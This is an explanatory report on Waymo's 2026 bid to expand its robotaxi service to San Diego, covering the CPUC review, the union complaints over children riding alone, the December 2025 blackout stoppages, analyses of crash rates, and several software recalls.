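CPUC staff counted 29 letters of support. Waymo counted 111 organizations behind them, because many groups had signed jointly. Blind people's organizations were prominent, including the National Federation of the Blind of California, the Foundation Fighting Blindness and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and chambers of commerce from San Diego, Sacramento, San Francisco and San José also wrote in support. State Assemblymember Josh Hoover was the only elected official on the staff's list.

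They mainly argued that robotaxis would reduce crashes and drunk driving and give more freedom to people who cannot drive. Some wrote about particular groups, such as older people, cyclists, women or people experiencing homelessness. Business groups expected economic benefits, and several letters mentioned cleaner transport.

The disability groups had also supported Waymo's earlier expansion. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Waymo Advice Letter* (2024), the organization's president expressed "unwavering support" for paid service in Los Angeles and linked it to the independence of blind and low-vision people. That June, 18 leaders of disability nonprofits signed the *Joint Comments in Support of Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which backed the CPUC's approval of the same expansion. They described themselves as advocates for the 4 million Californians with a disability. A car that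 comes when called and has no driver to object to a guide dog has an obvious appeal. Waymo requires no notice or paperwork for service animals.

At least ten of the 111 supporters also work with Waymo, according to the company's safety plan. They include LightHouse, the Braille Institute, Disability Voices United and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which, with Waymo, had helped create a road safety course for high schools. Waymo wrote in the plan that it supports nonprofits through event sponsorships and free or discounted rides, among other things. It did not say which of these groups, if any, it had paid or sponsored.

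CPUC staff did not receive 111 independent judgments of the service, because some of the supporting groups were Waymo partners. Their support could still be sincere, and blind people would have an interest in driverless cars without any partnership. Many signatories were also from San Francisco or Los Angeles, where Waymo already operated, so they knew the service better than San Diego residents could but had less at stake there.

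Some disability advocates in San Diego were dissatisfied. In March 2026 the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board (2026) warned the City Council that a service so dependent on technology could leave older people stranded without human help. It wanted Waymo to set up a dedicated hotline and a formal complaints procedure for disabled and older riders before starting service, and to show that it met accessibility standards before operating on a large scale. These were fairly specific criticisms of passenger service, which the CPUC regulates. But the board sent them to the council, which could not impose conditions on Waymo, and did so after the CPUC's February 17 deadline for protests.

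### The unions' case

The labor unions made the most sweeping demands, and did so outside the advice letter process. On February 2, 2026, while the protest period was still open, the Teamsters (2026) called on the CPUC to suspend Waymo's license in California indefinitely, but the union did not file a protest against the expansion. It represents 250,000 workers in the state, many of whom drive for work.

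The union's statement came days after news that federal regulators were investigating a Waymo that had hit a child near a Santa Monica school. Its leaders cited the collision and accused technology companies of wanting to replace skilled workers and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences. Peter Finn, a co-chair of Teamsters California, told the Los Angeles Times that an earthquake could leave large numbers of robotaxis frozen in the road while people tried to evacuate (*California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban*, 2026).

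The union was also campaigning for a state law that would require a human operator in every autonomous delivery vehicle. Waymo's operational design domain covers both rides and "goods delivery", so the law could affect its cars as well as trucks.

In March the Teamsters (2026) held a press conference outside San Francisco City Hall with Service Employees International Union (SEIU) Local 1021 and the city's firefighters' union. They objected to robotaxis blocking fire crews and threatening jobs. Quentin Booker, a sanitation driver, said the cars also regularly delayed garbage and recycling collection.

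The safety argument and the jobs argument call for different remedies. Better software or tighter operating rules might keep robotaxis from blocking fire engines, but making robotaxis safer would probably speed up any job losses among drivers. Nationally, the Teamsters address both concerns by opposing any autonomous vehicle bill that lacks a human operator requirement and a right for communities to set their own rules. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reported in May that labor groups had blocked bills favorable to the industry in at least eight states that year.

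SEIU took a more promising legal route on March 27, when it filed a formal complaint with the CPUC accusing Waymo of breaking its existing permit by carrying children riding alone. Under the Deployment Decision, only adults may charter a driverless car. According to SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo*, the union wanted the CPUC to suspend the permit until Waymo complied, penalize past violations, impose a $5,000 penalty for each future one and require age checks.

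The union argued that the rides endangered children, including its members' own, and gave Waymo an unfair advantage over members who drive for Uber and Lyft. Those drivers can lose their accounts for carrying unaccompanied minors without authorization.

According to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo admitted that children had ridden alone in its cars but denied breaking the rule. Waymo argued that the rule bars minors from chartering a car but does not bar the company from carrying them. It also invoked "unclean hands", the legal doctrine that people cannot complain of misconduct they have committed themselves, because Uber and Lyft drivers have also carried unaccompanied children, in violation of the rules.

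A complaint can address issues that the earlier protests could not, because it concerns what a company has done, both sides submit testimony, and the judge can hold a hearing on disputed facts. In August Commissioner Christine Harada set a schedule with a possible hearing on November 19 and final briefs due on December 23, 2026. SEIU must first show that it has standing, meaning that identifiable members suffered an injury, and then prove its case. A complaint also cannot produce new rules for the industry, so even a win might not bring the age checks SEIU wanted.

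### Waymo's reply

Waymo answered the two San Diego protests on February 24. Its assistant general counsel, Mari Davidson, argued that neither was a valid protest under General Order 96-B, because MTS and its taxi committee had not claimed that the application was incomplete or the safety plan inadequate. In Waymo's view, they had raised only general policy concerns about robotaxis in San Diego.

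On local control, Davidson cited the Deployment Decision, in which the CPUC refused San Francisco's request to limit robotaxis to "sandbox" trials run jointly with local authorities. The CPUC did not want a "patchwork of local regulations" or cities with "veto power" over the service. Davidson also cited the CPUC's 2023 ruling that San Francisco's objections to Waymo's first permit did not amount to a protest.

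In the reply, Davidson mentioned MTS's worry about "traffic disruptions" and classed it with the policy objections, but did not explain what Waymo would do about a car stalled on trolley tracks. That was enough under the CPUC's rules, and staff accepted the argument in August.

MTS might have done better to dispute the plan. The Deployment Decision requires a company to describe how it will respond to unsafe situations outside the car, and a robotaxi stopped on trolley tracks endangers its passengers. Waymo's section on rail explains how its cars avoid stopping on tracks, but not how Waymo would get riders to safety if a car did stop there. Staff might still have dismissed the point, as they dismissed the taxi drivers' criticism of the plan in 2024, but Waymo could not have told them that nobody disputed the plan.

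## The questions that delayed approval, December 2025 to August 2026

Waymo replied to the San Diego protests on February 24, 2026. By the next day, CPUC staff had suspended the advice letter through June 27 for further review, according to the CPUC's *Status of All Advice Letters*. On May 1, the staff asked Waymo for more information about how it protects riders when something disrupts its whole service and how it keeps children from riding alone.

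The suspension was routine. Insurance Journal reported during Waymo's 2024 application that CPUC rules give staff 30 days for a first review and up to 120 more under suspension, which they can extend by another 180. The first 150 days ended on June 27. Staff later moved the deadline to September 25, according to Electrek, using half of the 180-day extension. They could decide at any time before the deadline, and Waymo's existing paid service continued throughout.

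The two questions account for only part of the wait. Staff took 93 days to ask them, and Waymo answered in 14. A short extra protest period ended on May 28. Staff approved the expansion 78 days later, and their approval letter gives no reason for that delay.

Neither San Diego protest had mentioned children. San Diego MTS had cited the December power failure in San Francisco, but staff ruled its protest invalid. Staff can ask their own questions even if no one has filed a valid protest.

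### The blackout of December 20

Around noon on December 20, 2025, a power failure on Pacific Gas and Electric's network began knocking out traffic lights in San Francisco. The failure affected nearly a third of the city, and the Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay home. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time in the affected area.

Waymo (2026) gave these figures in a response it filed on January 30 in the CPUC's rulemaking. An administrative law judge, the official who runs a CPUC case, had asked what happened. Waymo's lawyers signed the response, but it was not sworn testimony.

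Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistance worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo chose this cautious design to keep cars from entering an intersection when they shouldn't.

By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or get them back to the depot faster. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without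 power.

Waymo did not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed, but the basic problem was that requests for human confirmation queued up. Asking a person for confirmation works well when a few cars meet a few broken lights. That evening a large part of the fleet needed confirmation at once, and each new request could lengthen the wait for other cars, while human drivers at the same intersections could take turns.

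### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo counted 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or nearly two per car. In a 2024 decision on data reporting, the CPUC defined a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, including advice from remote assistance.

More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving away by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, which works out to at most 63 stops, although some of those cars were parked out of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had switched out of autonomous mode and moved.

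The judge had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo did not say. By definition each lasted at least two minutes, so they totaled at least 53 hours. The total could be far higher, because a two-hour stop also counts as one stop.

Waymo had objected to this measure when the CPUC adopted it, arguing that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. A car in a traffic jam, for example, might ask for advice when it could have continued without help once the jam cleared. Waymo also said that not all the December stops were related to dark signals, and that the total might include stops caused by heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving or ordinary delays such as a crowded merge. It concluded that the total did not show how much its cars had affected traffic.

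Waymo is right that the figure mixes different kinds of stops. It presumably has the records to separate them, but it did not say how many cars were stuck at dark signals. It also gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday, which would have shown how unusual 1,593 was.

Outsiders cannot easily work this out. At a hearing on January 9, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. It then voluntarily released the December total but reserved the right to withhold the stoppage data in its quarterly reports from the public. The CPUC receives those reports, so its staff could make the comparison.

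The judge asked whether there were passengers in the stopped cars and how they got out. Waymo answered by describing its usual practice. It tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they may leave if they think it best. Support agents contact them when the software detects an interruption. Waymo did not say how many people were in the stopped cars on December 20 or how long they waited to reach an agent. This was probably the most important omission for the CPUC, because its part of the job is looking after riders. In the same filing, Waymo opposed any required response time for support agents and said there was no sign that customers had generally waited too long.

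Waymo also declined to speculate about how its cars had affected police and firefighters. The count of two cars moved by first responders is a poor measure of this, because it would leave out a fire engine that had to back out of a blocked street or an officer who had to direct traffic around a stalled car. That information would have to come from city records, like the 55 written reports that San Francisco's fire chief cited in 2023. Waymo cited the city's advice to stay home as a sign of how severe the blackout was, but emergency crews especially need clear streets in those conditions.

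### What Waymo changed

Waymo described two technical fixes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that the company can respond sooner. The second lets Waymo mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there attribute dead signals to the outage and send fewer requests.

The second fix addresses the cause more directly, since it shortens the queue. It probably also means cars will cross more dark intersections without a person confirming that it's safe. This may be a good trade if the cars nearly always read dark signals correctly. Waymo said they had done so in the "vast majority" of situations that day, but gave no percentage.

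Both fixes also apply only to power failures. An earthquake, the example a Teamsters leader raised in February, could overwhelm the same remote staff with requests about rubble or blocked roads. Waymo said that for emergencies in general, it has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock who can call on more than 100 specialists.

Waymo told the judge that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address. But CPUC staff returned to the subject three months later when they reviewed the expansion.

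### Children riding alone

The CPUC lets only adults charter driverless cars, so Waymo's California customers must be at least 18 to hold an account. The age limit does not stop a parent from ordering a car and putting a child in it.

In January 2026, The New York Times and the San Francisco Chronicle both reported on unaccompanied children using Waymo. The Chronicle's article, republished in Mass Transit as *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*, said that Waymo's interior cameras help catch violations, but that enforcement depends partly on honesty because the company also tries to respect riders' privacy. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, had acknowledged to a CPUC judge that the company knew of such rides.

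SEIU submitted these articles to the CPUC with its March 27 complaint, which is a separate case from the rulemaking. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) is 202 pages long and includes Waymo's safety plans and January 30 filing.

In that January filing, Waymo had asked the CPUC to lift the ban, and to decide this before any other issue in the rulemaking. In Phoenix it already lets teenagers aged 14 to 17 ride alone with a parent's permission, and it wanted to offer the same service in California. Waymo argued that the risks were much like those of teenagers riding alone with Uber or on public transit. It was willing to follow the CPUC's rules for Uber and Lyft on carrying minors, except those about drivers, but did not want the state to set a minimum age.

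There is a reasonable case for changing the rule. With a teen account, Waymo knows that the rider is a minor and that a parent has agreed. In California, the same teenager may use a parent's ordinary account, and Waymo has to guess the rider's age from a camera image. The rule also looked less consistent after June 29, when Uber announced that teen rides were available in Los Angeles, according to SEIU (2026). But the CPUC had not changed the rule for robotaxis, and the complaint was about whether Waymo had broken it.

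### How Waymo looks for children

On May 1, the same day staff sent their questions, WIRED published Aarian Marshall's *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*. Waymo said it records video inside its cars, and that support workers may review it in some circumstances or watch live in more urgent ones. It said it does not use facial recognition.

Stoddard gave a fuller description on June 30, at the first hearing on SEIU's complaint. According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026), Waymo checks by camera at the start of each ride. If the rider looks like a child traveling alone, a support agent may call the car and ask the rider's age. If the rider claims to be over 18, the agent stops asking but can still flag the ride. If Waymo finds that the account belongs to a minor, it suspends the account immediately. If a parent ordered the ride, Waymo sends a warning and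 suspends the account after a second violation.

Two judges questioned Stoddard about a hypothetical 12-year-old on the way to "Acme Middle School" who says yes when asked "Are you 18?". Stoddard agreed that Waymo can see inside the car and knows the destination before the ride starts. Asking riders their age is a weak check on its own, because minors have a reason to lie. Waymo could look more closely at trips to schools, although teachers and parents go there too.

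The process resembles the one Uber and Lyft described to the CPUC in 2016, in plans that SEIU attached to its complaint. Both companies relied on their terms of service, warnings and account closures. Uber argued that routinely checking riders' identification would be intrusive and exclude people without photo ID. But Uber and Lyft also had a driver in every car who could see the passenger, ask their age and refuse the trip. Waymo has to do all this with cameras and remote staff.

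### Is a child in the car a violation?

At the hearing, Stoddard expanded on Waymo's argument that the rule covers only who may "charter" a car. He argued that a child riding on a parent's account has not chartered the car, so Waymo did not violate the rule if it didn't know about the child and had tried to prevent such rides. If the CPUC read the rule more broadly, he thought it should judge Waymo by whether its precautions were reasonable, because punishing a company automatically under a vague rule would be unfair.

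Judge Leah Goldberg called the distinction "a little bit of wordplay". SEIU's lawyer, Scott Kronland, cited another passage in the Deployment Decision, which says that "no one under 18 may travel unaccompanied", regardless of who chartered the car. Kronland also noted that Waymo's own safety plan, which the CPUC had approved, prohibits these rides.

Waymo has the better argument if only the wording of the order counts, but the other passage makes it hard to believe that the CPUC meant to let parents send children alone. Even so, the judges doubted that a complaint was the right way for SEIU to get the penalties and new requirements it wanted. They asked whether the union had gone to the CPUC's enforcement staff, which it had not. Stoddard confirmed that those staff had already discussed unaccompanied minors with Waymo. Kronland replied that the union did not know what the staff were doing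 because the process was private.

On July 13, Waymo moved to dismiss the complaint, partly because the law on formal complaints refers to public utilities and Waymo is not one. SEIU replied by citing a precedent in which a taxi company complained that two charter-party carriers were picking up passengers who had not booked in advance. The CPUC held a hearing and ordered the carriers to stop.

There was still no public count of how many children were riding alone. On June 9 SEIU had asked Waymo how often it happened, what the company did to prevent it and how many accounts it had closed. Waymo wanted to wait until the judge had dealt with its legal objections, so SEIU asked her to order a response. In *Email Ruling Directing Parties to Provide Additional Information*, Goldberg (2026) noted that Waymo had argued for dismissal without addressing the content of the union's questions. She also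 asked SEIU to show that it had first tried to resolve the dispute with Waymo, as the rules require. Both sides had until August 14 to respond, and CPUC staff approved the expansion that same day.

### Waymo's answers to CPUC staff

Waymo answered the May 1 questions in a supplement to its application, Advice Letter 0004-A, on May 15. According to the CPUC staff's summary, Waymo described its age requirement for new accounts, how it detects minors and intervenes during rides, and how it enforces its terms of service. For major disruptions, it described its response teams, the changes it makes to operations and how it communicates with riders.

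Staff gave the public 10 days to protest the supplement instead of the usual 20, and received eight letters of support and no protests. The supporters included the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind of California, the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation and U.S. Representative Young Kim. San Diego MTS did not protest again, although the supplement covered the kind of disruption it had warned about. SEIU did not protest either, but it cited the supplement in its own case in July.

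Some of Waymo's measures are much easier to check than others. The table uses the details Waymo gave in January and at the June hearing.

| Measure | What an outsider can check | What only Waymo's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders must be 18 | Whether the app asks new customers to confirm their age | How many accounts belong to minors anyway |
| Camera check and call to the car | Whether an agent calls during a particular ride | How many suspected minors it flags, and what happens next |
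| Warning, then suspension | Whether a particular parent received a warning | How many accounts it has warned or suspended |
| Blackout alerts and marked areas | Whether cars block streets in the next big power failure | How many requests the cars send and how long they wait |
| Support for riders during a disruption | How long a particular rider waited | Waiting times across the whole fleet |

CPUC staff can see more than the public because they can demand records from Waymo, and the agency's field officers can inspect cars. But even Waymo's records would not show how many children its cameras had missed. Estimating that number would take an independent check, such as a review of a random sample of rides.

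Two incidents after the supplement suggested that supervising young riders was still difficult. In June the Los Angeles Times reported that children had sat in the windows of a moving Waymo and that the car had not stopped after a witness alerted the company. In July the Associated Press reported that police had detained two teenagers after a joyride in a Waymo in Northern California. SEIU cited both incidents when it opposed Waymo's motion to dismiss, but two incidents are weak evidence of how often Waymo's checks fail.

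CPUC staff found the supplement "responsive" to their request, meaning that Waymo had answered the questions. Staff set no target for catching minors or for how quickly stalled cars must move. It was also unclear what would happen if Waymo failed to follow its own procedures. At the June hearing, Stoddard said that departing from a safety plan could lead to enforcement, but that the CPUC had not yet dealt with the question. He added that companies revise their plans over time, so a penalty might not be appropriate if a company had replaced an old procedure with a new one.

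## Crash record and recalls while the application was pending, to July 2026

CPUC staff did not need Waymo's crash record to review its safety plan, and they did not ask for it in either of the questions they sent in May. During the review, Waymo filed two federal recalls and restricted its freeway driving for five weeks. It also published crash figures for 220 million driverless miles in June, and in July outside researchers published their own count for an earlier period. The good statistics are compatible with the recalls because, as far as the federal filings show, most of the failures behind the recalls caused no crash.

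On June 24, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The figures run through March 2026 and cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every crash, whoever was at fault.

### Where the 82% comes from

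The calculation itself is short:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)

Waymo's safety data page lists 0.71 crashes with any reported injury per million miles for its cars and 3.91 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Over 220.6 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 156 of these crashes, and average human drivers would have had about 863.

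The Waymo count comes from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. A crash counts if anyone inside or outside the car was hurt. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police databases do not count such vehicles either.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method for calculating the human figure, or benchmark, in a series of peer-reviewed papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. The researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

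They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the lower number makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

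Two adjustments then raise the benchmark. In the first, Waymo increases the police figure to account for unreported injury crashes, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 73%. Some correction is clearly right because Waymo has to report even minor injuries, but the 32% is a national estimate and the true figure may vary by city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

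The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does four fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, because that is what human drivers would average with the same mix of streets. Waymo reweights its benchmark this way, using small map areas. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

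The results vary a lot between cities. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury, through March 2026:

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 (whole Bay Area) | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
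| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |

Waymo's own rate in Los Angeles was only somewhat higher than in San Francisco. Most of the gap between the 62% and 90% reductions comes from the human benchmark, which is three times as high in San Francisco. A reduction measured in one city is therefore weak evidence of what the reduction would be in San Diego, even if the cars drove exactly as well there.

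### How certain are the figures?

Waymo's charts show 95% confidence intervals as error bars. An exact Poisson interval, the usual method for counts, gives a range of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in crashes with any injury, based on the totals above and treating the benchmark as exact. The range for serious-injury crashes is wider, about 82% to 99%, because the 94% reduction is based on only 3 Waymo crashes, against about 50 expected.

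These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark or in how Waymo classifies crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if the report has not arrived. With so few cases, a handful of late reports would change the estimated reduction. If the true number were 6 instead of 3, the reduction would be 88%, which is still large.

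Waymo includes deaths in the serious category but does not report them separately, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

Waymo also has an interest in the answer, since it wrote the method, supplies the mileage and files the crash reports. But it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation, and hiding an injury crash would be risky. NHTSA took action against Cruise for not fully reporting a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Peer review can catch a flawed method, but it is a poor way to find a crash missing from the data.

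### The insurance institute's count

The best outside check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal reports for all Level 4 companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, were not actual crashes or involved a person driving the vehicle, which left 736 usable cases.

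They removed robotaxi crashes that people would not normally report, rather than adjusting the human figures upward for unreported crashes. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. Crashes always met this standard if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if the damage was a scraped bumper. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met it or might have, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no driver.

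Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result even though IIHS used a different method.

The IIHS and Waymo figures for San Francisco differ. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo's 90% is higher partly because it covers only crashes with injuries, while IIHS counted all reportable crashes. The human benchmarks also differ. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury benchmark is close to the IIHS figure in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it is still nearly four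 times as high, at about 4.9 per million miles against 1.3.

Geography probably explains most of this. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drove. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, since almost all its driving in those years was in the city, but the 90% figure depends heavily on that one adjustment. By the IIHS figures, Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although that is based on only five crashes.

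IIHS has some ties to Waymo. It used Waymo's mileage data because no other source exists. Two of the three researchers had also written a checklist for this kind of study with Waymo staff, and Waymo's data page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. These ties matter less because the institute chose its own data on human drivers and decided which crashes to count.

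Its study found no deaths involving driverless Waymos, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate in the same data, human drivers would average about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none.

Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which helps answer the complaint that Waymo compares new vehicles with old ones.

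### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to injure, an advantage unrelated to how well they drive. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, later tried to measure this effect across several companies. In a set of fairly severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts someone. The estimate covers only the chance of injury once a crash has happened, so it does not mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's overall reduction.

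Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer. It is also reasonable to count having fewer people exposed as a benefit, although it shrinks if empty robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

The types of crash also suggest that the cars drive differently from people. Through March 2026, Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected under the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 60 expected. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 73 compared with 139 expected, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

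In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo, another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the 40% difference could be due to chance. Better robotaxi software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by inattentive drivers behind the car, but braking without warning can make those crashes more likely.

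Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so none of this shows how its cars compare with a sober, attentive person. The benchmark is the right one for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but it is a low standard for a professional driver. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

### Freeways and new cities

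Waymo sought a permit that covered freeways, but its safety figures exclude them because, it said, it had too few freeway miles for a comparison. IIHS had no driverless freeway miles to study because its data ended in 2024. Among human drivers in the IIHS sample, 22% of police-reported crash involvements were on freeways.

Freeways have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so many of the situations in which Waymo has done best don't arise there. Their much higher speeds also make a mistake or an unexpected stop more dangerous. The published figures were not enough to tell whether Waymo was safer than human drivers on freeways.

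The evidence for expanding to new cities is stronger. Waymo's injury rate was below the human benchmark in all five areas, including Atlanta, which it first analyzed in June. San Diego and Sacramento are probably more like Los Angeles and Phoenix than like anywhere the cars had never driven. Still, Teoh and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to future locations. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts were also cautious, because Waymo's record came only from urban roads it had already mapped.

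### School buses

Some failures barely appear in crash rates. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains why.

Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In a new software release, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Together, the feature and the change meant that a car waiting for a school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and move off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, which could kill a child.

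Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22 and found the cause in October. It sent out a fix between November 5 and 17. By then police had issued 12 citations connected with the fault, though no car had hit anyone. On December 2, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles after considering several factors, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

A recall of this kind is mostly paperwork. Waymo owns the cars and had already replaced the software, so nobody had to take a vehicle to a dealer. Because the cars share software, one correction reaches the whole fleet in days, but one bad update can also give thousands of cars the same fault. Waymo's published crash rates combine all its software releases, so a fault that lasts two months and causes no crashes does not show up in them.

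### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened an investigation.

Unlike the school bus incidents, this collision should appear in Waymo's statistics, which include minor injuries to pedestrians. Through March 2026, its cars had 6 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 81 predicted by the benchmark. So a child is probably much less likely to be hit by a Waymo than by an average driver covering the same miles.

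A city can use the average rate to estimate how many injuries to expect, but the rate doesn't show whether the car drove well enough in the collision outside a school. A careful person might slow down more than usual there, expecting a child to appear. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which seems the better test for a single collision.

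### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen on other higher-speed roads, and driving into deep water could cause a loss of control.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, using weather controls and changes to its maps. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it filed the recall on May 6. The filing described the restrictions as temporary because Waymo was still developing the final fix. In California, Waymo could set and lift such limits on its own.

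### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in November 2025, and five months later its cars started driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such cases, 6 in Phoenix and 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a planned freeway ramp closure on April 11, and five more drove past such signs on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help its cars better recognize and respond to closures.

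Then on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was underway. The software had either failed to recognize the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until it could find and fix the causes.

The April measures were evidently not enough. They may have helped with closures that Waymo knew about in advance, but a car also has to respond correctly to unexpected cones. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day, which shows that a robotaxi fleet's errors can come in clusters, whereas human drivers who enter work zones each make a separate misjudgment.

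Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information and decided on a recall on June 8. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that this was the company's second recall in just over a month. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

The first version of the filing, dated June 17, described the fix only in general terms, but NHTSA's amended version of July 2 gives details. The new software is better at recognizing freeway work zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It also improves how the car responds to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made changes outside the car to better identify planned closures and let remote assistance do more if a car entered one.

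Waymo began installing the software on June 16, began returning its cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The CPUC had not yet decided on the expansion in July, when the repair had been in use for only a few weeks.

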